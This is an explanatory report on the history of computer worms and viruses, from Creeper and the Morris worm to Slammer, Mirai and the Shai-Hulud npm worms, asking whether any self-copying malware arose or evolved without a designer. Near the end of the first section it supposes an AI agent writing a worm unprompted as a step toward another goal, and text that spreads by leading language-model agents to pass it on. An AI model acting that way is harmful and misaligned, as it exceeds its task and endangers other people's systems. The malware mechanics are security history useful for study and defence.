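# Designed computer worms and the absence of malware that evolved on its own: evidence on unplanned replication

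## What counts as an unplanned replicator

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other files or documents and spreads when people use them. A worm is a self-contained program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Both are malware, software that works against the people whose machines run it. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) dates Elk Cloner, the first virus to spread much beyond a small circle, to 1981, and reports that several thousand viruses were known by about 1993, most of them for MS-DOS, the operating system of the early IBM PC.

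Every lineage of self-copying software that researchers have traced seems to start with someone who set out to write a program that copies itself. The first biological replicators on Earth presumably arose without a designer, and biological viruses keep changing although nobody revises them. Judging whether software could do the same requires both evidence and a definition of "unplanned", because the word covers several quite different events.

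### Viruses, worms and replicators

The technical sense of "virus" goes back to a computer security class that Adleman taught at the University of Southern California in November 1983. Adleman (2024), in *Darwin Turing Dawkins*, recalls that a student named Fred Cohen described a program that users would take for something useful and that would copy itself once they ran it. Cohen wrote the program and released it on the department's shared computer, where its copies soon spread and gave him complete control of the machine. Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself", so the definition allowed for changed copies almost from the start.

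Spafford thought Cohen's formal definition was too broad because it would also class compilers, text editors and file-transfer programs as viruses. He describes a virus as a segment of machine code, typically 200 to 4,000 bytes long, that copies itself into larger host programs when it runs. He distinguishes the component that spreads the virus from the "payload", which does something else, such as deleting files or showing a message. Some viruses have no payload, and damage to a payload can leave the spreading component working.

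How far the copying goes also matters. *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, by the antivirus researcher Bontchev, covers macro viruses, which consist of one or more macros, small programs stored inside office documents. Bontchev requires "recursive" replication, meaning that an infected document must be able to infect a second one, the second a third, and so on. He does not count the many would-be viruses that copy themselves once and stop, usually because of a bug that the writer never found.

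The term "replicator" comes from evolutionary biology, where Richard Dawkins defined it broadly as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". Hamlet's soliloquy fits that definition, and Adleman guesses that its copies in books, computers and human memories may number over a billion, but people and printing presses make those copies. The definition is too broad for malware because it would include every popular photograph. In this report, a replicator is anything that causes further copies of itself to be made, where the copies can do the same.

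"Causes" is a bit of a stretch in that sentence because, as Spafford pointed out, viral code copies nothing by itself. The computer does the work, just as the blueprints for a Xerox machine build nothing until somebody follows them. But genes also need elaborate molecular machinery to copy them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) stresses, and few biologists would deny that genes are replicators. A worm differs from the soliloquy because it consists of instructions for making the copy, and a machine that carries them out produces a new worm.

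### The conditions for evolution

Something can copy itself indefinitely without evolving. The standard list of what else evolution needs comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), who gave three principles in *The Units of Selection*: individuals differ, the differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, prefers a later version in which offspring need only inherit the trait. If tall individuals have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height has no effect on anyone's success from then on.

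Programs can evolve by natural selection if their copies inherit traits, vary, and differ in fitness. Fitness is the expected number of successful copies that a replicator makes in its environment.

One of Godfrey-Smith's examples applies to software almost unchanged. Suppose that every program of type A becomes two each day, every program of type B becomes two every two days, and copies are always of their parent's type. The As then multiply by 2 each day and the Bs by √2, about 1.41. If the population starts with one A and 1,000 Bs, there are roughly 1.05 million As and 1.02 million Bs after 20 days, and after 30 days the As make up about 97 per cent of the total, without anyone having picked them out. This result depends on three conditions. If the population had no A to begin with, there would be nothing to select. If each copy were fast or slow at random, whatever its parent was, A's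 speed would give its descendants no advantage. And if A differed from B only in a label that had no effect on copying, its share would stay near one in a thousand.

Every program in the example, of either type, has exactly two offspring. The types differ only in how soon they reproduce, so a count of offspring that ignores time would show no difference in fitness. Because a worm's success depends largely on speed, its fitness means the number of copies made within a stated period.

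According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, a population can meet the conditions and still not evolve, for instance when selection holds several variants in a stable balance. A single round of selection only changes the proportions of existing variants. New and complicated adaptations need many rounds, with fresh variation in each.

Godfrey-Smith also does not require variation to be random or selection to be natural rather than artificial. On a literal reading, ordinary malware may well already meet the three conditions of variation, inheritance and differential fitness. Spafford reports more than a dozen variants of some PC viruses, a few differing by only two or three instructions, and attributes them to programmers who wanted to get past antivirus software or cause a different kind of damage. Variants that get past the scanners leave more copies, which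 inherit whatever got them past. Spafford refused to call this evolution, and in the everyday sense he was right, because programmers made the changes. The three conditions do not exclude such cases, so any claim about unplanned evolution has to add two requirements, that the changes are accidental and that nobody chooses among them.

### Four meanings of "unplanned"

Given those requirements, we can distinguish four things writers mean when they call a replicator unplanned, each of which has a test.

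- **An intended replicator with unforeseen behaviour.** Someone wrote the program to copy itself, and that same program, unaltered, did something its author had not expected.
- **An accidental variant.** The program differs from its parent because of error, damage or chance mixing, nobody intended the difference, and its copies can still make copies.
- **Wild-evolved malware.** Outside the laboratory, accidental changes have accumulated in one lineage because they helped it spread, with no person choosing them.
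- **An emergent replicator.** The self-copying program, or self-copying pattern of behaviour among software agents, has no ancestor that anyone designed to copy itself.

Unforeseen behaviour is very common in self-copying programs. Spafford attributed most virus damage to bugs and interactions that the virus writers had not anticipated, and the Internet Worm of November 1988 clogged machines as it "spread out of control". Cases like these are good evidence that people misjudge what self-copying programs will do, but not that self-copying can start by itself, since somebody intended the copying in every case.

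Some virus variants arose by accident. Bontchev describes macro viruses that lost or exchanged some of their macros and kept spreading, and a working variant that antivirus programs produced when they tried to remove a virus they had misidentified. Spafford's statement that programmers are the only source of change to computer viruses is therefore too strong, at least for macro viruses.

An accidental variant can become widespread without selection, either because it landed on a busy network or because it copies as well as its parent and has been around just as long. To show that selection favoured it, a researcher would have to establish that the change was an accident, that the variant then spread better than its parent, and that the change was the reason. To show that a lineage evolved in the wild, the researcher would have to do this repeatedly along one line of descent. Few real outbreaks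 leave records good enough for that, so selection may have acted without anyone noticing, and even a large family tree of variants may have arisen without it.

Whether a replicator is emergent depends only on how it originated, not on how it changes later. A wild-evolved worm could descend from one that a student wrote, and an emergent replicator might never change. *Flibi night* (Ferrie, 2011) analyses W32/Flibi, a virus written in an attempt to make it evolve new behaviours. Someone designed Flibi, so it was not emergent. Its descendants would still have counted as wild-evolved if chance mutations had accumulated in the wild because they helped it spread.

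### The claim that people engineered them all

The best-known statement that no malware has been seen to evolve on its own comes from Dimitris Iliopoulos and Christoph Adami of the Keck Graduate Institute and Péter Ször of the antivirus company Symantec. They first published their paper in 2008. In the longer text, *Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011), they put the number of new malicious programs that attackers created in 2007 at over 700,000. They wrote that all the new viruses were "as far as we know, the product of human engineering" and that, apart from a hint and some failed attempts, self-evolving malware had yet to appear.

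Ször was well placed to know, and the claim is honestly hedged, but it is an expert's judgement, not the result of a survey. The paper describes no attempt to trace where the 700,000 programs came from. "Malicious programs" is also a broader class than viruses, since many of them do not copy themselves. Among so many programs, an accidentally damaged virus could easily be mistaken for a minor version that someone wrote deliberately.

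The same paper also reports accidental variants from earlier years, including thousands of macro viruses that an error in Microsoft Word produced through random corruption. Under Bontchev's rule that a different set of macros makes a different virus, each surviving corruption was a new virus that nobody engineered, and the claim would fail as a generalisation about the whole history of malware. The version worth examining, which holds up much better, is that every known lineage begins with a program someone designed to copy itself, and that none is known to have acquired new abilities by accumulating accidents. This version rules out emergent replicators and malware that evolved in the wild, but it allows for many accidental variants.

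Iliopoulos and colleagues thought malware had failed to evolve largely because nobody had built any that could, not because of any law of nature. They argued that most variation in malware was "cryptic", meaning that it changed a program's appearance but not its behavior, so copies did not differ in reproductive success. This is a little too strong, because appearance affects survival where scanners search for known patterns of code. The paper itself cites a virus that escaped most scanners after chance damage to a nonessential part of its code. But the larger argument does not depend on this point. Random changes to ordinary machine code nearly always break it, whereas a virus able to pick up whole working functions from other software would produce useful variants far more often. The researchers expected such a virus to evolve complex adaptations if its environment offered something to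 exploit.

For decades, the world's computers have run an enormous number of programs that copy files, exchange data and encounter errors. If self-copying readily arose from this activity, antivirus companies should have found a clear case. They apparently have not, which suggests that it arises very rarely in conventional software. AI agents are programs that use a language model to read text, write code and carry out tasks in several steps. Whether self-copying would be as rare among them depends on why it is rare in conventional software. If the reason is that random damage almost never produces working code, the absence of a clear case is weaker evidence about agents, because a language model can write working code and repair broken code. Such variation is far from random, but Godfrey-Smith's conditions do not require randomness. If the reason is instead that a stray self-copying program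 has little to exploit before someone deletes it, the absence of a clear case is much stronger evidence about agents.

Agents also produce cases that are hard to categorize. Suppose an agent, without being told to, wrote a worm as a step towards some other goal. The worm would be neither engineered by a human nor evolved. It would also fail the test for emergence, since the agent designed it to copy itself, so it would be a designed replicator that no person planned. Or suppose a passage of text led one agent to send it to others, which sent it on in turn. The passage would fall somewhere between a worm and Hamlet's soliloquy, because a language model can treat ordinary prose as instructions. If no human or machine had written the passage to spread, and the recipients' copies kept spreading, it would meet the test for an emergent replicator even though it contained no code.

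## Early worms and what their authors did not intend

The early record is a good place to look for any self-copying that started without anyone planning it, because few programmers then knew what a self-copying program would do once running. The best-known cases date from 1971 to 1988. For most, the author or someone who took the program apart left a detailed account.

### Creeper, Reaper and ANIMAL

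Bob Thomas wrote Creeper in 1971 at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a Massachusetts company that worked on the ARPANET, the Internet's predecessor. History of Information's *The Creeper Worm, the First Computer Virus* gives the usual popular version, in which Creeper was self-replicating and "copied itself to the remote system", where it displayed the message "I'm the creeper, catch me if you can!"

Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, give a different account, compiled with help from friends who had worked on the ARPANET. In it, Thomas's Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another computer running the same operating system (TENEX), transfer itself and its files there, and continue. It used one machine at a time. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson then made a version that "also replicated itself at times", and a second program, Reaper, that went through the network looking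 for copies of Creeper and logging them out.

Tomlinson's later email answers to js, in *Q&A with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper "Virus"*, fit this account. So Thomas's Creeper moved, and Tomlinson's version sometimes copied itself. However, Shoch and Hupp warned that their history was probably not fully accurate, and Tomlinson was recalling events from about four decades earlier, had kept no code, and may have been one of the people they consulted. Still, the two accounts agree, and the popular version seems to have merged two programs into one.

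Neither man was trying to make anything spread for its own sake. Thomas had a contract to build a system, RSEXEC, that would let programs move to a less busy computer, or to wherever their data was, and Creeper demonstrated it. Tomlinson told js that he could not recall exactly why replication had seemed interesting, but he thought he had imagined a program that finds more data at another site and splits off a second instance to deal with it. He also saw how this could go wrong. A program that failed to notice it had already visited a site might go on replicating and jumping forever, and that possibility led to Reaper. (Elsewhere in the interview he says he wrote Reaper purely for the satisfaction of having done it.)

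Creeper could have visited at most 28 machines. Their operators had agreed to install RSEXEC, which transferred the program, and Thomas's group ran the demonstration only a few times. Tomlinson answered "No" when js asked whether Creeper had ever caused unintended problems.

ANIMAL, which John Walker wrote in the mid-1970s for UNIVAC mainframes, was a game in which the computer tried to guess what animal the player was thinking of. Walker later said that so many other sites asked for copies that he got tired of sending out tapes. In 1975 he added a routine, PERVADE, that ran while somebody played. It looked through the directories the player had permission to change and put a copy of the game in each one that lacked an up-to-date version. When a user with wider permissions played one of these copies, the game spread to directories that earlier players could not change. People then carried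 it to other installations on the tapes they exchanged.

Walker intended the copying to save him work, but he did not choose which sites the game reached and had no way to recall it. To avoid damaging anyone's files, he had PERVADE check tables kept by the operating system. When UNIVAC changed the format of those tables, the routine stopped spreading. Walker had not planned this, but the program failed safely because he had written it cautiously.

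### The Xerox worms

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where more than 100 Alto computers shared a local network and were almost entirely idle at night. They wanted to use this idle capacity to run computations across many machines. They had described the work by May 1980 in *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980), and took the name from the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*.

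A PARC worm consisted of several "segments", each a copy of the same program on a different machine, and each stored the number of segments the worm should have. The segments reported to one another regularly. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as lost and chose a segment to replace it. The chosen segment asked other computers in turn whether they were idle. When it found an idle one, it asked that machine to restart over the network and supplied a copy of the worm to load. An Alto would restart only if it accepted the request. Shoch and Hupp also left out any code that could write to a local disk, so that a worm could not damage a colleague's files.

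One night they left a small worm running on a few machines to test this mechanism. In the morning they found dozens of machines apparently crashed. If someone restarted the usual memory test on one of them, the worm soon loaded itself and crashed the machine again. Some of the machines were in locked rooms, and nobody could tell where the surviving segments were. The two had built in an emergency stop, a special message that told every segment to quit. It stopped the worm, leaving about 100 crashed machines around the building.

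Shoch and Hupp speculated that a copy of the program had become corrupted, so that its start-up code no longer worked. This would explain why the worm kept crashing machines. When the worm was short of members, a segment looked for a new machine, which loaded the program and crashed, leaving the worm still short. A crashed Alto could not answer the network, so each failure also left one fewer machine available. A worm built to occupy a handful of computers could therefore crash nearly all the computers on the network without growing.

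The corrupted program does not qualify as an early accidental variant, because its new copies crashed before they could make any of their own. The corruption may have accidentally affected how copies were made, but that explanation was only ever a guess.

Shoch and Hupp identified two ordinary network faults that could also make a worm grow, without any corruption. Sometimes machine A could reach machine B but B could not reach A, so one segment detected no problem while the other looked for a replacement. Somebody might also disconnect the equipment joining two halves of the network. A worm with one segment in each half would then become two worms, since each segment would lose contact with the other, treat it as dead and recruit a replacement. When the halves were rejoined, there would be too many segments.

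In response, the researchers had segments exchange more information, programmed any segment that kept losing contact to quit on the assumption that it was itself at fault, and wrote a "worm watcher" that could shut down any worm that grew past set limits. They reported that after the test period the worms ran flawlessly until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

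### Cohen's virus and the Christmas Tree message

Fred Cohen's 1983 virus, which Adleman recalled spreading through a shared university computer, was also an experiment with safeguards. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) notes that Cohen dated its "birth" to 3 November 1983. Cohen wanted to test whether a program could take over a multi-user system by spreading from one user's files to another's. He got permission first, attached the virus to a program that displayed the layout of a user's files, and told people about that program on the system's bulletin board. The virus ran with the permissions of whoever started an infected program, so it could infect any file that person could change. According to Cohen's published account, he kept control by triggering every infection himself, and he cleaned the files afterwards.

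In all five trials, the virus gave him full control of the system within an hour. It took under 30 minutes on average and under five in the fastest trial. He had expected the virus to work, but its speed surprised him and alarmed the administrators so much that they refused to allow more experiments. Some people whose files became infected had known that the test was under way.

The Christmas Tree message of December 1987 had no such controls. A student at the Clausthal University of Technology in West Germany wrote it, reportedly to send a greeting to friends. It arrived as an email containing a short program. When a recipient ran the program, it drew a Christmas tree on the screen while sending a copy of itself to everyone in the recipient's address files. The program replicated, but it was not quite a worm because each copy needed a person to run it. Later email worms also relied on people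 opening whatever a familiar person had sent.

The message spread from the student's own network into BITNET, which linked universities, and into IBM's worldwide internal network, and its copies brought both to a halt. Such rapid growth is easy to overlook. If each recipient has 20 addresses and half the people who receive the message run it, the number of people who run it grows tenfold at each step until the address lists start to overlap. Without overlap, it reaches 100,000 people five steps after the first person. The student had planned for the program to mail itself to a person's contacts, but he apparently had not considered that it would go on to their contacts too.

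### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the Internet Worm on 2 November 1988. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Morris*, a summary of the appeal in his criminal case, he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was, and he started the worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide that it came from Cornell. The worm got into other computers through flaws in two common network services, by guessing passwords, and by exploiting the trusted connections often set up between machines on a network. Each time, it passed on a short starter program and compiled versions of itself for the two types of computer it could run on.

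Spafford, who had read reconstructed versions of the code, found no instructions to destroy data or send it to anyone. But the worm loaded many machines so heavily that they could do nothing else. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), by two members of the MIT team that took the program apart, calls it a virus and traces the overload to repeated infection of the same machines. Morris had written a safeguard against reinfection but then deliberately weakened it.

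In Spafford's reconstruction, a newly arrived copy made a first round of attacks on other machines and then usually looked for another copy on its own machine. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers, and whether the sum was odd or even decided which would quit. One time in seven, however, the new copy skipped this check and all later ones. Spafford calls such copies "immortal". The exception was probably meant to stop administrators from defending a machine with a program that pretended to be the worm.

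Eichin and Rochlis report the same one-in-seven chance. The court of appeals wrote instead that the worm was programmed to copy itself every seventh time a computer answered that it was already infected. The code used a random draw rather than a count, and the new copy was already running on the machine when the draw took place. Under either description, about one arrival in seven leaves an extra copy over the long run.

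Suppose a machine already has one copy, and r more arrive every hour. On average r/7 of them skip the check and stay. Each of the others leads to one copy quitting, either itself or the one it found, so those arrivals add nothing in the long run. After t hours the expected number of copies is therefore

1 + rt/7.

At one arrival an hour this hardly matters, since there are fewer than three copies after 12 hours, but at 35 an hour there are 61. The rule does not limit the number of copies, so a smaller fraction than one in seven would have slowed the growth without stopping it.

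The copies that lost the draw also kept running for a while. Before quitting, each one had to gather its lists of targets, try the obvious passwords for every account, and try at least ten words from its built-in list, and it attacked other machines in the meantime. If this took d hours, about 6rd/7 of these copies would be running at any moment. The table sets d to half an hour for illustration; the real delay depended on how many accounts a machine had and how slow it had become.

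| Arrivals per hour | Lasting copies after 6 hours | Lasting copies after 12 hours | Condemned copies still running at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 7 | 13 | 3 |
| 35 | 31 | 61 | 15 |
| 70 | 61 | 121 | 30 |

At these values, for the first three hours, the copies due to quit outnumber those that will keep running indefinitely. An administrator who looked at a machine early in the evening might therefore have seen mostly copies that were due to quit.

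More than one in seven copies stayed, because any error during the check also made a copy permanent. Eichin and Rochlis describe several ways this could happen. If a few copies reached a clean machine within about 5 to 20 seconds of one another, they would all look for an existing copy, find none, and try to start listening for newcomers. One would succeed, and the rest would hit an error and stay permanently. A slow machine could also make the exchange of numbers time out, so a heavily loaded machine was more likely to keep new copies, which loaded it further. If half the arrivals stayed instead of a seventh, permanent copies would build up three and a half times as fast.

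Arrivals also became more frequent as copies accumulated, because more copies in a neighbourhood meant more attacks on each machine there. If every lasting copy in a group of infected machines lands on another member of the group twice an hour, spread evenly, each machine with n copies receives 2n arrivals an hour and keeps 2n/7 of them. The number of copies then doubles about every 2.4 hours. One copy per machine becomes about 31 after 12 hours, compared with 4.4 if arrivals had stayed at two an hour.

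Spafford thought the worm could grow exponentially on a local network because its main loop seemed to force each copy to infect another local machine on every pass. But he found a bug that made the routine responsible return before attacking any directly connected machine, and Eichin and Rochlis doubted that this code had ever worked. The feedback did not depend on this routine, because infected machines could still find each other through their stored lists of trusted computers, and a new copy had no record of which machines earlier copies had infected.

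Todd Nugent of the University of Chicago's computing department reported one disconnected machine on which the worm seemed to have copied itself 85 times. If the one-in-seven rule were the only cause, the worm would have had to arrive about 600 times, or 50 times an hour for 12 hours. It seems more likely that some of the 85 were copies already due to quit and that errors had prevented others from ever quitting, but nobody recorded the arrival rate.

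The number of infected machines is also uncertain. The press repeated a figure of 6,000. According to Eichin and Rochlis, people at MIT guessed that a tenth of their own 2,000 machines were infected, and reporters applied the same fraction to the roughly 60,000 computers then on the Internet. Orman (2003) says in *The Morris Worm* that at least one computer in 20 was infected, which would be 3,000 or more.

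Some of the disruption came from people's reactions. Many sites shut off their mail, which blocked one route of infection but also the warnings. At 3:34 on the first morning, Andy Sudduth of Harvard anonymously posted three steps that would limit the spread. The message took about 20 hours to get past one mail relay.

It is harder to tell whether Morris wanted the worm to stay small than the legend of an experiment gone wrong suggests. The appeals court found that he had underestimated how often machines would be reinfected. Spafford concluded from the code that the worm was meant to infect as many machines as possible and be hard to stop, though he thought its attempts to limit copies on one machine suggested a lack of understanding rather than indifference. These views are compatible, since Morris wanted the worm to reach many computers with few copies on each, but failed to control the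 number of copies.

### Programs meant to stay within limits

Every one of these programs except Creeper did something its author had not planned. The unplanned part was how far or how fast the program spread, or what happened to the machines. The copying itself was intended, so these programs count as intended replicators that behaved in unforeseen ways.

When a worm exceeds its limit, the extra copies are in a sense unplanned, but the worm makes them by the same steps as the planned ones. The PARC worm was supposed to occupy a fixed number of machines, yet it recruited the hundredth exactly as it had recruited the second. The failure was in the part of the program that decided whether another copy was needed, which depended on messages from other machines that could be lost or misleading. The Morris worm's limit was fragile for a similar reason, since two copies had to complete an exchange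 before either would quit. Cohen's limit held, but he was approving each infection himself.

A single fault can disable a limit on a worm's copying, but the worm was able to copy itself from the beginning, and only that ability is relevant to how replicators originate.

Shoch and Hupp designed the PARC worm's segments to replace lost segments, but they did not design the worm to reproduce as a whole. When the network divided, a two-segment worm became two worms, and each could have split again in the same way. This reproduction was unplanned, but it happened only because each segment already had instructions for copying itself, so the worm is not an emergent replicator.

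Thomas's Creeper comes closest to unplanned replication. To move a program between computers, a system normally sends a copy and then stops the original. If the second step had failed, Creeper would have been running in two places, and both copies would have kept travelling and perhaps split again, although Thomas had not set out to write a program that multiplied. There is no report that this happened. If it had, Thomas would still have written the copying himself, and the only unplanned part would have been that the original kept running.

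## Email and network worms, and where their variants came from

The early worms ran on networks of at most tens of thousands of machines. From 1999 the largest worms reached hundreds of thousands of machines or more, one of them in under 14 hours, so there were far more copies that an accident could alter. But analysts who traced successful variants of these worms nearly always found that a person had edited the program, rebuilt it from its source code (the text a programmer writes) or corrected the first author's mistake.

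### Worms that anyone could edit

Melissa, a macro virus that spread by email, appeared in March 1999 in a Word document on Usenet, a system of public discussion groups. According to Chen and Robert's *The Evolution of Viruses and Worms*, its macro sent the virus to 50 people from the reader's address book and infected the template that Word used for other documents. Melissa reached 100,000 machines in three days. ILOVEYOU, also known as Love Letter, appeared in May 2000 as an email attachment. It mailed itself to everyone in the address book and also spread through shared folders and chat channels.

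Both programs travelled in readable form. Word will display a document's macros to anyone who looks, and ILOVEYOU was a script, a program kept as plain text. Within days people were sending out versions of ILOVEYOU with a new subject line and message, one of which posed as the confirmation of a Mother's Day order. That probably helped, since someone who had heard the warnings about love letters might still open a receipt. As with the PC virus variants that Spafford described, a person chose each change. (Melissa, like other macro viruses, could also change by accident, because of the way Word handled macros.)

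Chen and Robert trace the Anna Kournikova worm of 2001 to a toolkit that built viruses from menu choices, so its maker didn't need to edit any code. Hybris, from October 2000, fetched encrypted updates from a newsgroup, which let its author change copies already on other people's machines. Worms of the early 2000s came out in quick series of variants, which Chen and Robert took as a sign of growing coordination among authors, though rivals editing one another's programs would produce the same pattern.

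### Code Red's random numbers

Code Red attacked web servers running Microsoft's IIS software. CAIDA, a San Diego group that measures Internet traffic, dates the first version to 12 July 2001. Each copy ran 99 threads, or parallel tasks, that picked Internet addresses at random and tried to break in. A program usually calculates its "random" numbers from a starting value called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) explains that every copy went through the same lists of addresses because the worm's author had fixed the seed.

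Each new copy started at the top of the lists, where the worm had already infected every vulnerable machine. Only the copy furthest down a list could find new machines to infect, so the whole population grew about as fast as a single copy could infect others. Staniford and colleagues estimated a rate of 1.8 machines an hour for the corrected worm, which would give about 300 infections in a week. If a copy on a fast machine had overtaken the leading one, the total might have reached the low thousands. These estimates are hard to reconcile with Chen and Robert's figure of 200,000 infections in six days, and Staniford and colleagues write that the first version never compromised many machines.

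On 19 July, at about 10:00 UTC, a second version appeared that used a different seed on each machine. It exploited the same flaw in IIS and had nearly the same code. CAIDA counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours.

### The growth of a scanning worm

Staniford and colleagues modelled this outbreak with the logistic equation, which epidemiologists had long used. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and K the number of machines that one infected machine can infect per hour while nearly all the others are still clean. Once the share reaches *a*, only 1 − *a* of its hits land on a clean machine, so

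da/dt = K a (1 − a),

which has the solution

a(t) = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))).

T is the moment when half the vulnerable machines are infected. Early on, the infected share doubles every (ln 2)/K hours, and later it levels off. The model assumes that the worm picks targets at random and that nobody repairs a machine while the worm is spreading.

Hourly counts of the worm's probes at one site gave estimates of 1.8 per hour for K and 11.9 for T, just before noon US Central time. As a check, if one machine began at 10:00 UTC (5 a.m. Central) and there were 359,000 to infect, half should be infected ln(359,000)/1.8 ≈ 7.1 hours later, a few minutes after noon.

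Slammer, also called Sapphire, was much faster. It attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, and the whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply from the victim. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one, in the first minute. The equation then gives

K = (ln 2)/8.5 ≈ 0.082 per second, or about 4.9 per minute.

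They put the rate, K, at 7 per minute, but that seems to be the number of doublings per minute, since 60/8.5 is about 7.1. K should also equal the number of addresses each copy tries per second times the share of all addresses that are vulnerable. They estimated 4,000 tries per second, and there are about 4.3 billion addresses, so a doubling time of 8.5 seconds implies roughly 88,000 vulnerable machines. They had counted about 75,000 and called that a lower bound.

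The equation predicts that Slammer would infect half of 75,000 machines in 2.3 minutes and 90 per cent in 2.7. Moore and colleagues report that it passed 90 per cent within 10 minutes. The model fitted very well for about three minutes, until the worm's traffic had filled so many network links that growth slowed.

### Authors' updates and leaked source code

Conficker began to spread in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows and infected millions of computers, though Smith (2014), in *Malware "Ecology" Viewed as Ecological Succession*, calls infections extremely difficult to count even for a worm this easy to detect. Its authors released at least four more versions by April 2009 and added new ways to spread, such as shared folders and USB sticks. Infected machines checked a changing list of web addresses for updates and accepted only files with the authors' digital signature, so a damaged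 update would have failed the check. One version used a new cryptographic function, MD6, whose designers then corrected a flaw in their published code. A later version of Conficker contained the correction, which a copying error could not plausibly have produced.

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, took over cameras, routers and other household devices by trying factory-set passwords, and controlled about 600,000 of them at its peak. An infected device reported any other device it could log in to, and a server run by the operators installed the program there from a master file, not from the infected device's copy. Damage to the program on one device therefore could not spread to the next. Mirai changed because its author posted the source code on a hacker forum at the end of September 2016, and other groups made their own versions with new passwords or new ways into particular routers.

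The Shai-Hulud worms also began as one group's program and later became available to others. They spread through npm, the public registry where JavaScript programmers get packages of each other's code. An infected package steals a developer's credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of that developer's packages. Shai-Hulud appeared in September 2025, a month after attackers stole credentials through a toolkit called nx. Krebs on Security (2025) noted that the nx attack, unlike Shai-Hulud, did not copy itself. CyberScoop reported that the November wave reached almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 code repositories in under 24 hours.

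Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes the waves of April and May 2026 to a group called TeamPCP. It counted 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages by the end of 11 May. The next evening, someone published the worm's full source code. On 19 May, another wave released 639 versions of 323 packages in about an hour.

Other people soon made copies. TechNadu's *First Shai-Hulud Worm Clones Emerge in NPM Supply Chain* describes a package that was a direct clone with its own control server. On 1 June, someone used a version called Miasma to infect at least 32 Red Hat packages. A researcher quoted in Security Affairs' *Shai-Hulud worm copycats emerge after source code leak* saw more and more npm malware that people had "vibe coded", meaning they had an AI model write it from loose instructions.

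ChainDrop, another Shai-Hulud variant, followed in August. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reports about three times as many packages as Antipov (2026), who counts 444 in *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm*. The two counts may measure different things, since one package can have many infected versions. In October the security company JFrog traced another npm worm, testmetest, to 42 legitimate repositories, according to IlSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda*. An earlier investigation had found it only in accounts the attackers controlled.

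### Why so much copying changed so little

Every Slammer probe contained the entire worm, and infected machines sent more than 55 million probes a second at the peak. Seven minutes at that rate would produce about 23 billion copies. But nearly all of them went to addresses with no vulnerable machine and produced no further copies. Computers and networks also rarely make copying errors that go undetected.

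The chains of copying were also short. If a worm spreads according to the logistic equation and infects each machine once, the average infected machine is ln N copying steps from the first, where N is the number of machines infected. That is about 11 steps for Slammer and 13 for Code Red's second version. If an accident had made one copy of Slammer spread 10 per cent faster when 1,000 machines were infected, that variant would have grown from 0.1 per cent of the population to about 0.15 per cent by the time the worm had reached all 75,000 machines. A second useful change to the same variant would have had even less time to spread.

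Slammer's copies went through different sets of addresses on different machines. A mistake in the worm's random-number routine mixed in a leftover value from the victim's database software, and that value depended on the software's version. But each new copy took the value from its own host, not from its parent, so the differences were not inherited and selection could not act on them.

Code Red lasted longer. It lived only in memory, so restarting a server removed it, but the server could catch it again. The worm was supposed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month, but machines whose clocks were wrong kept it going until the next month began. Staniford and colleagues estimated that K was only 0.7 when the worm came back on 1 August, because administrators had repaired slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers. The worm's fitness had fallen by about 60 per cent, although its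 code had not changed. A variant would have needed a working attack on some other flaw to get into a repaired server, and a chance error is unlikely to produce one. Nimda, which appeared that September, had about five ways to spread, one of them through back doors that another worm, CodeRedII, had left behind.

In the following months Code Red returned more strongly each time, and Staniford and colleagues could not say why. They did not tie the increases to any change in its code, though an adapting worm might show the same pattern. More ordinary possible explanations are that CodeRedII, which competed for the same servers, shut itself down on 1 October as its author had programmed it to, and that people may have kept installing unpatched servers.

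### How analysts recognise a variant made by hand

The general claim that people designed every variant has weaker support than one might expect. Smith, who worked from a Symantec list of 13,599 malware families and major variants, wrote that all new variants found so far "have been human designed". He wrote this while explaining why he excluded the disguises that some viruses generate for themselves, and he did not trace the variants individually. The accidental macro viruses Bontchev described are counterexamples to his claim.

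Vlachos, Ilioudis and Papanikolaou (2012), in *On the Evolution of Malware Species*, studied the WildList, a monthly record of malware that researchers had found outside laboratories. The ten largest families made up 38 per cent of the list in July 1993 and 77 per cent in January 2010. They attribute this growth to well-maintained code that its writers could keep upgrading. This explanation is plausible, but they grouped the entries by name without comparing code, so some of the variants could have arisen by accident.

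Analysts can do much better with individual worms, because they can compare the programs. In December 2025, a new Shai-Hulud strain appeared in a little-used package. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), concluded that someone had disguised the program again from its original source, because the differences did not look like edits to an existing copy. Techzine reported that the strain tried to download a file under a different name from the one it was stored under. This mismatch was much more likely a programmer's mistake than damage to the code, because the strain also had better error handling and supported more systems.

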